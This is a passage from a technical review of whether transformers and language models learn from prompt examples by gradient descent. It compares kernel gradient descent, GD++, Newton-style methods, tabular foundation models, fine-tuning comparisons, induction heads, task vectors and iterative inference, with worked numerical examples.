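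On this scale, an exact multiple of the identity scores 0 and a random 5 × 5 matrix typically scores about 0.98. A network that compared the raw inputs without correcting for the stretching would score 0.51. For most combinations of labels and attention scores, the distances fell towards zero during training. In two combinations, the distances for a few matrices levelled off at around 0.2, the distance of a diagonal matrix whose entries vary by about 20% around their mean. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the optimiser had got stuck or found a different stationary point.

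The measure does not depend on the size or sign of the multiple. With exponential scores, the multiple's size sets the width of the kernel, so three layers could all measure 0 while each using a different kernel. A negative multiple would also measure 0, even though it gives the highest scores to dissimilar inputs.

The network's design also supplies much of the construction, including tokens that pair each input with its label. During training, the network had to learn the right way to compare inputs and suitable step sizes. It did so in most cases, which is good evidence about those two parts of the algorithm. The experiments don't show whether a less constrained network would learn the parts that the design supplied.

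### Networks that also transform the inputs

Theorem 2 removes one of the constraints by letting each layer add A_l Σ_i K(B_l x_i, C_l x_j) x_i to the input at position j, where A_l is a free matrix. Under the same symmetry assumptions, there is again a stationary point of the kind described, now with A_l equal to a multiple of the identity. At that point, the network alternates between correcting its predictions and transforming the inputs.

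With linear scores, the transformation is

x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ x_i

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found this rule in trained networks and named the combined algorithm GD++. The rule shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the remaining regression problem easier. It changes each eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix to λ(1 − γλ)². In the earlier two-example prompt, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, and the best single step size leaves half the error. With γ = 1/3, applying the rule once changes the eigenvalues to 0.35 and 0.38. A gradient step of the right size then removes 96% of the remaining error, whatever the labels.

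GD++ still fits the description of functional gradient descent. The later layers take exact gradient steps with a new kernel, as they do after an MLP that changes every input by the same formula, but in GD++ the kernel also depends on the inputs in the prompt.

Trained networks with several linear layers do better than the same number of plain gradient steps. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer that the network applied twice, it almost perfectly matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent with one additional parameter, γ. For a network with five separate layers, they chose a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and again found nearly perfect agreement. Averaging trained and constructed weights no longer worked for five layers because the simple correction for scale did not keep the loss from rising, so the evidence there comes mainly from the agreement in predictions.

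Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurements with A_l free and nonlinear scores. Most matrices again approached multiples of the identity, including A in the first two layers. The third layer's A has no effect, because nothing uses the inputs after the last layer. In one combination, some matrices stalled at a distance of about 0.2. They leave it to later work to explain what the input transformation achieves with nonlinear scores.

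### Attention scores that match the data

If trained networks use attention scores as a kernel, they should predict best when the scores match the process that generated the labels. Cheng and colleagues generated labels from processes with linear, ReLU and exponential similarities, and trained a separate network for each combination of process and attention type (linear, ReLU, exponential or softmax). Among the networks without softmax, those whose attention matched the process had the lowest loss. A network with one linear and one exponential head did as well as the matching single-head network on linear or exponential data, and better than both single-head networks on labels that mixed the two.

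The ReLU case also fits the theory, but less well. ReLU scores are not a kernel, so Cheng and colleagues had to replace the negative eigenvalues of the score matrix with their absolute values to get a valid covariance for the labels. ReLU attention did best on the resulting labels, but it fell well short of the optimal predictor, and adding layers did not close the gap. They suggest that a single attention head cannot easily reverse the sign of only some eigenvalues.

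These results are good evidence that trained networks use the similarities in their scores, but weaker evidence that they use them for gradient descent. Any method that compares inputs, such as a weighted average of nearby labels or a faster way of solving the kernel regression equations, works better with a suitable measure of similarity.

### Convergence speed and the case for Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer a rival account in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They observe that trained networks converge too fast for plain gradient descent, and argue that the networks behave more like a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

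In linear regression, the curvature is the matrix S = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, and the least-squares solution is S⁻¹ Σ_i y_i x_i. The iterative Newton method, also called Newton–Schulz, approximates S⁻¹ by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

If S is a single number s, the error of the approximation is 1 − sM, and each iteration squares it, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by the same factor at every step.

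If M starts as δ times the identity, k Newton iterations give exactly the same predictor as 2^k steps of gradient descent with step size δ. The two-example prompt with labels 1 and −1 and δ = 0.5 shows this difference in speed.

| Steps or iterations | Prediction, gradient descent | Prediction, Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
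| 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Every number in the Newton column also occurs under gradient descent, only later. The prediction at one layer therefore cannot distinguish the two methods, and one has to look at how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. (Fu and colleagues start M from a multiple of S, so the match is not exact in their runs, but each iteration still squares an error in the same way.)

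Researchers trained a 12-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax, the causal mask and MLPs, on the linear task of Garg and colleagues, with up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer at every depth to get a prediction from each layer. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to that layer's, and did the same for gradient descent steps.

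Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Progress slowed in the last layers. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to refine them because the error is already tiny.

Another experiment used harder data, in which the inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions changed at random between prompts, so no fixed weights could rescale the inputs to equal variance. The network still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary data, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

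The linear match between layers and Newton iterations does not prove that the network runs Newton's method, since BFGS, a different second-order method, matched the layers in the same way. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They do prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations exactly using k + 8 layers. But a 12-layer network built that way would run only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matches. The trained network must therefore work differently from this construction, even if its predictions improve at a rate similar to Newton's method.

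### GD++ is also a second-order method

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) made the contrast between gradient descent and Newton's method less sharp by proving that GD++ also converges at a second-order rate. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, and ε the desired accuracy. Plain gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, while GD++ with suitable parameters needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε), the same as iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues cite this result in a later version of their paper as support for their own claim.

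Fast convergence per layer is therefore evidence against plain gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but it does not distinguish GD++ from Newton's method. It also does not rule out functional gradient descent in general, because each layer of GD++ is still a functional gradient step after a change of inputs. GD++ and the Newton construction differ in what the tokens contain at intermediate layers. Under GD++, the label slots of the examples hold prediction errors that shrink from layer to layer, while in the Newton construction the labels stay unchanged until the network has finished approximating S⁻¹.

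*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, a 2025 paper on networks trained for numerical linear algebra, also recovers a fast method from the trained networks. Its update is closely related to Newton–Schulz but also works for systems whose matrix is not positive. By contrast, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) summarises earlier regression studies as finding that transformers basically learn gradient descent. It describes this as natural because attention computes products of inputs, and gradient descent replaces division with repeated multiplication and addition. But the Newton update 2M − MSM also uses only products and sums, so this reasoning doesn't favour either method.

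Part of the resemblance to regression algorithms comes from the architecture rather than training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear transformer, whatever its weights, holds a prediction that is linear in the query's input, though the coefficients can depend on the prompt in complicated ways. Because even an untrained network has such a linear model at each layer, evidence about training has to come from how the model changes from one layer to the next.

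What a transformer learns also depends on its training tasks. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts whose labels contained different amounts of noise, with the noise level hidden from the network. GD++ did poorly on these prompts, much like ridge regression with one fixed penalty. The trained networks did better by also shrinking the label slots by a factor that depends on the sum of the squared labels. Noisier prompts tend to have larger labels, so the networks shrink them more, roughly as ridge regression with the correct penalty would. With 20 examples and noise of variance 5, the correct penalty scales the least-squares solution by about 20/25 = 0.8.

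The learned updates also had a term like momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward. Networks with diagonal weight matrices, which take only a few numbers per layer to describe, predicted about as well as unrestricted ones. So even in this very simple architecture, training can find an algorithm that nobody had written down before.

### Kernel ridge regression in GPT-2-style networks

Yan and colleagues trained a standard architecture, a 12-layer GPT-2-style network with 8 attention heads, to predict nonlinear labels. Training ran for 500,000 steps on prompts with up to 40 examples, and each input had five coordinates. The labels came from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. For these data, kernel ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance, 0.0025, is the best possible predictor. The team trained separate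 networks for inputs drawn from a cube, a normal distribution and a sphere.

Like Fu and colleagues, they trained a separate linear readout for every depth. Most of the drop in squared error occurred in the first few layers, and by the last layer the error was close to that of kernel ridge regression. It reached that level in fewer layers for short prompts than for long ones.

They then compared the predictors themselves. For each prompt and layer, they collected predictions at 200 new queries and found the sum of bumps centred on the examples that best reproduced them. As depth increased, the coefficients of this sum became more closely aligned in direction with those of kernel ridge regression. The coefficients were fitted to the network's predictions, and the network need not store them anywhere.

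Several controls make the result more convincing. The linear readouts might have produced much of the similarity themselves, so Yan and colleagues put readouts on a network with random weights. The similarity stayed near zero at every depth and the error barely changed, whether they reused the old readouts or trained new ones. They also replaced the separate readouts with the trained network's own final layer. The predictions were noisier at middle depths but approached the same result.

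Another control compared the network with ridge regression under the arc-cosine kernel, a kernel that had not generated the training data. This similarity rose and then fell in the later layers, while the similarity with ridge regression under the Gaussian kernel kept rising. The network therefore approached the solution for the kernel that had generated its training data, and not just any smooth fit to the examples.

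Yan and colleagues varied the label noise at test time and compared the late layers with ridge regression that kept the penalty from training. The network did slightly worse than ridge regression when the labels were nearly clean and slightly better when they were very noisy. Stopping before full convergence would have this effect, since it acts as extra regularisation.

None of this evidence identifies the algorithm the network uses. Yan and colleagues compared each layer with the steps of five solvers: plain Richardson iteration, the preconditioned version from their softmax construction, conjugate gradient, gradient descent on the coefficients, and gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Plain Richardson iteration is functional gradient descent on the penalised loss, written in terms of coefficients. All five solvers matched the late layers almost equally well, because they all converge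 to the same answer and a network close to that answer resembles the late steps of each. The number of solver steps that best matches a layer mostly reflects how fast the solver converges.

The comparison also leaves out Newton's method and GD++, the most important alternatives in the linear case, so it does not extend the speed test of Fu and colleagues to nonlinear labels. Yan and colleagues conclude that trained networks refine their predictions towards kernel ridge regression, and that the experiments may not settle which solver the networks use. The first conclusion is well supported, and the second is right because the five matches are nearly equal.

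### Models for real tables

Tabular foundation models are transformers that predict one column of a table from the others. They learn in context from labelled rows, much like the networks above. Developers usually train them on synthetic tables, but people use them on real data. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) study six of them: three versions of TabPFN, two sizes of LimiX, and TabICL. Their main tests use 49 binary classification datasets, and they report broadly consistent results for regression and multiclass classification.

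Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer and found that all six models already predicted well at an early depth. Performance rose abruptly and then, in some models, improved slightly more. The researchers also skipped, repeated and swapped layers without retraining.

The constructed network, with six layers, one fixed kernel and δ = 0.5, predicts 0.82 in the two-example prompt, where the final answer is 1.

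| Change | Constructed network | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Skip one layer | 0.76, whichever layer it is | Large losses for early layers, little or no loss for later ones |
| Repeat one layer | 0.87 | Slight gains for some layers in some models |
| Swap two layers | 0.82, no change | Generally sensitive, TabPFN v2 most of all |

The early layers' importance is compatible with gradient descent if those layers first prepare the data. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the table more before it reaches these layers, depended less on them. Rezaei Balef and colleagues therefore think that early layers mainly turn the input into a form that later layers can use.

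The swaps are harder to explain. In the simplest version of the construction, every layer uses the same fixed kernel, so the order of the layers does not affect the final prediction. The sensitivity to order counts against this version, but it does not rule out GD++, where order matters because each layer changes the inputs for the next. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that swapping may disrupt layers that have adapted to one another, or that it is harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once.

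In another test, they skipped a layer and measured performance after each later layer. When the skipped layer was in the middle or late part of the model, performance often dropped and then recovered. The constructed network does this too. Skipping its third layer leaves the prediction 0.14 behind where it would otherwise be at that point, but only 0.06 behind after the sixth layer. But layers with overlapping functions could compensate for one another in the same way without following a gradient.

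In the final experiment, Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested whether one layer, applied repeatedly, can replace several. They trained three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applies a single layer up to six times. The looped model had 20% of the six-layer model's parameters and did almost as well, while the single layer used once did clearly worse. Looping does not save time, since the looped model does as much computation as the six-layer one. Both models did worse than TabPFN 2.5, and the result may not hold for larger models.

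The gradient descent construction can use the same weights at every depth, so we would expect a layer that repeats the same update. But a looped layer could also run GD++ with a fixed γ or another iterative method. The looped model's design also forced it to reuse its layer, so its success does not show that the separate layers of an ordinary tabular model all perform the same update. Testing that would require comparing each layer's update with a gradient computed from the labelled rows, which the study did not do.

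## Whether language models learn from prompt examples by gradient descent

The regression networks in the previous section were trained directly to learn from labelled pairs. A language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a by-product. Whether it does so by gradient descent on a loss over those examples is therefore a separate question.

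The tasks differ too. In the prompt that gives translations of "maison" and "chat" and then asks for "chien", the answer "dog" appears nowhere in the examples. Kernel regression that starts from zero could only return a mixture of "house" and "cat". If a language model performs gradient descent here, it must start from a predictor, or work in a function space, that already encodes a good deal of French.

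Some researchers claim that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning, changing the model's behaviour as if gradient descent had adjusted its weights. The construction of Cheng and colleagues suggests, more modestly, that the model may keep a small predictor in its residual stream and correct it from layer to layer. Most experiments on language models test the fine-tuning claim.

### Attention as a weight update

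Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made that claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, starting from an older piece of algebra. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with initial weights W₀ on inputs x_i. It changes the weights by ΔW = Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ, where e_i is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on x_i, times the learning rate. On a new input x, the trained layer computes

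(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_iᵀx)

The last sum is linear attention, meaning attention without softmax, with x as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals e_i as values. A trained linear layer therefore has a dual form, which is the untrained layer plus linear attention to its training data.

Dai and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. They drop softmax and the scaling factor from a language model's attention and separate the example tokens h_i from the rest of the prompt. For a query vector q, the examples contribute

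Σ_i (W_V h_i)(W_K h_i)ᵀ q = ΔW q

where W_V and W_K are the value and key matrices. Attending to the examples thus has the same effect as adding ΔW to the matrix that describes attention without them. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors W_V h_i "meta-gradients".

For linear attention the algebra is correct, but the reversed version contains no loss. The error signals e_i were derived from a loss, whereas the values W_V h_i come from the value matrix. The equation holds even if that matrix is random, but the resulting weight update does not fit the examples. ΔW is a gradient step on the prompt's examples only if the values are proportional to the prediction errors. In the earlier prompt, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) and labels 1 and −1, using the inputs as keys and half the labels as values gives (0.25, −0.43), the first gradient descent step for linear regression.

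### The comparison with fine-tuning

Only the experiments can provide evidence about real models. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 prompt examples from each of six text classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, in the same order, for a single pass, changing only the key and value matrices. They list four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share, but one restates the claim that both perform gradient descent, and the other three follow from how they set up the comparison.

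They found that prompting corrected, on average, 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. But prompting was also far more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5% correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. At that accuracy, prompting would probably make most of the same corrections as fine-tuning whatever its mechanism. Even if all its mistakes fell on sentences that the model had originally got wrong, it would still correct three quarters of those sentences.

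Dai and colleagues also compared how the two procedures change the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, against about zero for random changes. A cosine of 0.19 means the changes are 79 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Two changes that improve a model at the same task are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble random changes, even if they arise in different ways.

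### Noise and untrained models as baselines

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that even this small similarity is partly an artefact. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose z is the output without examples, and r and r′ are noise vectors perpendicular to z and to each other, each with three times the squared length of z. Then z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z. After scaling, the changes from z point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine is 1/4, whereas without scaling it would be 0.

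Pure noise can therefore score higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also ran the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the attention outputs was 0.09 for both trained and untrained models, so training is not needed to explain that similarity. The result is less clear for a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores. Trained models averaged 0.22 and untrained ones 0.15, but the untrained models scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

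The model's structure also gives reason to doubt the fine-tuning claim. When a model reads examples, each layer's computation can depend only on earlier layers. Fine-tuning updates each layer using gradients passed back from the output, so the update also depends on later layers. It is not obvious how a single forward pass could reproduce that update.

Deutch and colleagues tested a form of fine-tuning without this problem. It uses the model's final output matrix to turn each layer's output into a next-token prediction, and trains each layer only on the loss from its own prediction. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, and the average similarity of the changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. They still consider these similarities low, and suggest that a weaker version of the hypothesis might hold.

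The objection about later layers does not apply to Cheng and colleagues' construction. The gradient there is for a simple predictor whose errors are already in the label slots, so each layer has the information needed to compute its step.

### Example order and output probabilities in LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared prompting with several kinds of fine-tuning in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first argue that if prompting is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

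Shen and colleagues put eight examples from a news classification dataset into ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, even when the fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two optimisers whose results can depend on order.

This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on all the examples at once, but not a similar algorithm under a causal mask. Sander and Peyré's causal kernel descent is one such algorithm, and its predictions depend on the order of the examples. Any method a language model runs on its examples has to work under such a mask, so we should expect some sensitivity to order.

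The output probabilities are harder to reconcile with fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than those from two prompts that gave the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also used the data less efficiently. Its accuracy on four datasets was 36% to 49% with eight examples and 65% to 75% with 512, while prompting usually did better with only a few.

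These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that prompting is a form of fine-tuning. They are less informative about whether the model uses gradient descent to train a small predictor in the residual stream. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, and they note that searching every possible part of the model was not feasible.

Their argument from the weights is also weaker. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But a network could run the same computation in a rotated coordinate system, where the matrices would have few zeros, so counting zeros doesn't settle whether the computation is present.

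### An exact identity between context and weights

The dual form of Dai and colleagues required dropping softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an identity that needs no such approximation because it places the weight change in the MLP after the attention layer. Let A(x) be the attention output for a query x on its own and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W. Leaving out the residual connections, define

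ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Then (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(C, x), so the changed MLP without the context gives the same output as the original MLP with it.

For example, let W be [[1, 2], [0, 1]], and let the attention output be (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The formula gives ΔW = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]], so W times (2, 1) and W + ΔW times (2, 0) both equal (4, 1). Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the changes to W that make the two products equal, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

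The identity holds whenever A(x) is not zero, even if the weights are random, the prompt contains no examples, or a recurrent network replaces attention. It therefore can't show that a model has learned to do anything in particular with its prompt.

Dherin and colleagues describe the weight changes as gradient descent. As tokens join the context one at a time, the formula produces a sequence of weights W₁, W₂ and so on. Each change is a gradient step on its own loss, which is linear in the weights and has a slope defined to match the change. Any sequence of numbers can be described as gradient descent in this way. For example, the sequence 0, 5, 2 follows from a step of size 1 on the loss −5w and then another on the loss 3w. These losses have no minimum and don't depend on whether the model's predictions are right.

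Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this part is purely algebraic. To get a meaningful loss, they choose particular weights for linear attention and recover one step of least squares, much as von Oswald and colleagues did. They also compare the implicit weight changes with actual fine-tuning in a transformer trained on linear regression. Both lowered the test loss in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that the implicit changes improve predictions, but only in a network already trained for regression.

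Another difference from gradient descent is that ΔW depends on the query. Gradient descent on the prompt's examples produces a single predictor that answers all queries. In a one-layer network trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would replace the context for all queries, fitting it to as many as 100. Fitting the change to more queries made it work better on new ones. A similar test on a language model would be more informative than the identity, because the algebra doesn't guarantee that one change will work for all queries.

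Later work extends the identity to more realistic architectures. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, cover every token position and every layer, include layer normalisation before each block, and check the result on linear regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, derive weight changes for current architectures and test them on Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They reproduce the prompted model's output almost perfectly by recomputing the changes for every new token.

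Goldwaser and colleagues' main prompt asks for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. The prompt has no labelled examples, and so no loss on them for gradient descent to reduce, yet the identity holds just as well. They also point out that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output. They choose theirs partly for being small and easy to interpret, so the form of the update reflects their choice as well as the model's computation.

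### Exact gradient steps for words

Language models predict words, which are categories, so several exact gradient steps require a larger block such as that of Wang and colleagues. Each category c has an embedding vector w_c, and the model turns a function f into probabilities by applying softmax to the dot products of f(x) with these vectors. For N examples and step size α, a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss is

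f_new(x) = f(x) + (α/N) Σ_i (w_{y_i} − E_i) K(x_i, x)

where E_i is the average embedding under the current probabilities for example i. The difference w_{y_i} − E_i takes the place of the prediction error. If the model already gives the right category a probability close to 1, the difference is close to zero.

Self-attention computes the sum over examples, and an additional self-attention head erases the old value of E_i. Cross-attention then recalculates E_i, using f(x_i) as the query and the category embeddings as both keys and values. Its softmax weights are exactly the predicted probabilities, so its output is the average embedding under those probabilities.

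Wang and colleagues first compared networks of this form with freely trained ones on artificial data. Given enough training prompts, the two performed almost identically, with either one block or two. The freely trained two-block network needed more than 25,000 prompts to reach this performance, while the one with the built-in algorithm needed fewer than 5,000. They also prove that the construction is a stationary point of the training loss, under assumptions like those of Cheng and colleagues and with the same limits.

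The image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 900 classes for training and 100 others for testing. Each prompt contained feature vectors, computed by another network, for ten pictures from each of five classes. With two or three blocks, the gradient descent network was about as accurate as a linear classifier fitted separately to each prompt. So the algorithm works on realistic data, at least when another network supplies good features.

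In a language test, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 200 story endings generated by one-layer models trained on children's stories. The gradient descent model scored somewhat lower than an ordinary one-layer transformer, and adding an MLP closed most of the gap. The gradient descent model has about 8,000 attention parameters, compared with 6 million in the transformer. But both models also learn a 512-number embedding for each of 50,257 tokens, which adds about 26 million parameters to each model.

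The story model treats each earlier word as an example whose input is its position and whose label is the word, so its kernel compares positions and ignores meaning. Because the model takes only one step, it never corrects an error. It adds up the embeddings of earlier words, weighted by position. This model comes close to a transformer, which suggests that one-layer models of simple stories need little from attention. The result is weak evidence that larger language models perform gradient descent, since Wang and colleagues built the algorithm into the model.

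### Copying heads and task vectors

Other researchers have explained learning from prompts through induction heads, without assuming that the model minimizes a loss as it processes the prompt. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. After "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, such a head raises the probability of "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

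Some attention heads match earlier examples by category. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a prompt in which each line has two words and a number that depends on their types. A month and an animal get 0, a month and a fruit get 1, a colour and an animal get 2, and a colour and a fruit get 3. At the colon before the number, one head directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. It often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to a different type.

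An attention head that combines the labels of similar examples does nearly the same thing as the first step of functional gradient descent, so finding one doesn't show whether the model learns by gradient descent. To find out, researchers can check whether later layers give less weight to examples the model already predicts well, as gradient descent would.

Task vectors provide a different kind of explanation. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson took a vector from the middle layers of a language model that had just read several examples of a task. They inserted it while the model processed a new query without examples, and the model often performed the task. Todd and colleagues obtained similar vectors, which they call function vectors, from the outputs of a few attention heads. On this account, the examples help the model identify a task it has already learned, such as translating from French,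 and the weights supply the answer. This explains the answer "dog" more easily than copying does.

Task vectors and gradient descent can be compatible. If translation from French corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, a gradient step on the examples could move the state in that direction. Finding the vector shows what the examples produced, but not how the model computed it.

### Changing the labels and the order

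The accounts make different predictions about altered prompts. The predictions in the first three rows of the table assume that the model gets all its information about the task from the examples, and those in the last row assume that it already knows the task.

| Account | Random labels | Consistently reversed labels | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples at once | Accuracy falls to chance | Answers reverse | No change |
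| Gradient descent under a causal mask | Accuracy falls to chance | Answers reverse | Answers can change |
| Copying labels from similar examples | Accuracy falls to chance | Answers reverse | No change if attention depends only on content |
| Identifying a known task | Little change | Little change, unless reversal is itself a known task | Little change |

*When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on classification and multiple-choice questions in which giving the prompt examples random labels lowered accuracy only modestly. The examples may have helped mainly by showing the format and the set of possible answers, as the task account predicts.

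A model that learns from its prompt by gradient descent can also answer correctly when the prompt's labels are random, if it starts from a good predictor. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the model already predicts 0.8 where the answer is 1. Random labels average zero, so gradient steps pull the prediction towards zero without, on average, changing its sign. Reversed labels are a better test because they pull the prediction past zero. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large language models tended to follow reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to what they had learned in training. Large models therefore use the labels in a prompt, although copying would explain this just as well as gradient descent would.

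The order of prompt examples still affects results in more recent models. *Order Matters* (2025) compared how much results vary when the examples change and when only their order changes, in models including GPT-5-Nano and Gemma-3-27B. Choosing different examples caused only about 14% more variation than reordering the same ones. Gradient descent on all the examples at once should give the same result in any order.

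Adding examples does not always reduce sensitivity to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of the same examples at different prompt lengths. On tasks that need little reasoning, accuracy varied little between orders, in line with earlier findings that sensitivity to order falls as examples are added. On reasoning tasks, where the examples contain worked solutions, the variation grew as examples were added. The paper interprets this as learning that depends on the path through the examples. That is compatible with some sequential algorithm, but it does not show that the algorithm is gradient descent, and worked solutions are much more complicated than labels.

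### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compares language models with two kinds of classifier trained on the examples in the prompt. One learns by gradient descent, and the other copies the labels of the nearest neighbours. The language models behaved like both, but only when the examples were highly relevant to the query. When two different algorithms fit about equally well, the comparison is stronger evidence that the model uses similar examples than that it runs either algorithm.

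A better test would look for the prediction error itself. The same paper summarises 2025 research which found that language models, like people, show the inverse frequency effect, in which rare examples influence later behaviour more than common ones. Learning from prediction errors should produce this effect because surprising examples cause larger errors, whereas simple copying would not be expected to. But a Bayesian learner, which updates the probabilities of different hypotheses, also changes its beliefs more after a surprising observation.

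A related theory covers prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that attention with suitable weights can combine these answers according to their scores, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, so this too is mainly a result about what attention can compute.

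*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) adds real gradient steps while a model reads a document. In models with softmax attention, these steps lowered the loss by 5–20% and did better than attention over the full text. If attention already had the same effect as such steps, we would expect a smaller gain, unless its implicit descent stopped early. Gradient steps and attention also differ in what they retain. On eight benchmarks of long documents and factual knowledge, the updated weights retrieved nothing, although attention retrieves facts from a prompt well.

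Models that combine softmax with linear attention gained less than 1%. The paper's explanation is that their internal state already performs the adaptation. This is plausible, because a linear attention layer actually stores the matrix Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ that Dai and colleagues had to obtain by dropping softmax. Some linear attention layers go further and update their stored matrix S by the delta rule,

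S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

which is exactly one gradient step of size β on the loss ½‖Sk − v‖². Such a layer performs gradient descent on every token by design. Its loss measures how well S recovers each value from its key, so whether this amounts to descent on the prompt's labelled examples depends on whether training has made the keys represent inputs and the values represent labels.

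## Whether a language model's layers refine one prediction

Most text that a language model processes contains no labelled examples, so its layers usually have no prompt loss to descend. Each layer might still improve the same next-token prediction, lowering its loss a little. Researchers call this hypothesis iterative inference. The model cannot see the actual next token, so a layer can at best make updates that usually lower the loss.

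### Why training favours steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues derive the hypothesis from a first-order approximation. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state h. A block that adds F(h) to the state changes this loss to

ℒ(h + F(h)) ≈ ℒ(h) + F(h) · ∇ℒ(h)

and the error of the approximation shrinks with the square of the update's size. If the gradient is (2, −1), for example, the update (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss by about 0.3. Applying the formula to every block from block i onwards gives

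ℒ(h_final) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + Σ_j F_j(h_j) · ∇ℒ(h_j)

Training lowers the left-hand side, and can do so by making the dot products negative. This only weakly constrains an update's direction, because any update less than 90 degrees from the negative gradient satisfies it.

The argument applies only to the sum, so a single block can raise the loss if other blocks offset the increase. In the two-layer network from an earlier section, for example, the first step quadrupled the loss. The argument also requires small updates. In two of the four residual networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, early blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, far too much for a first-order approximation. Later blocks changed it much less.

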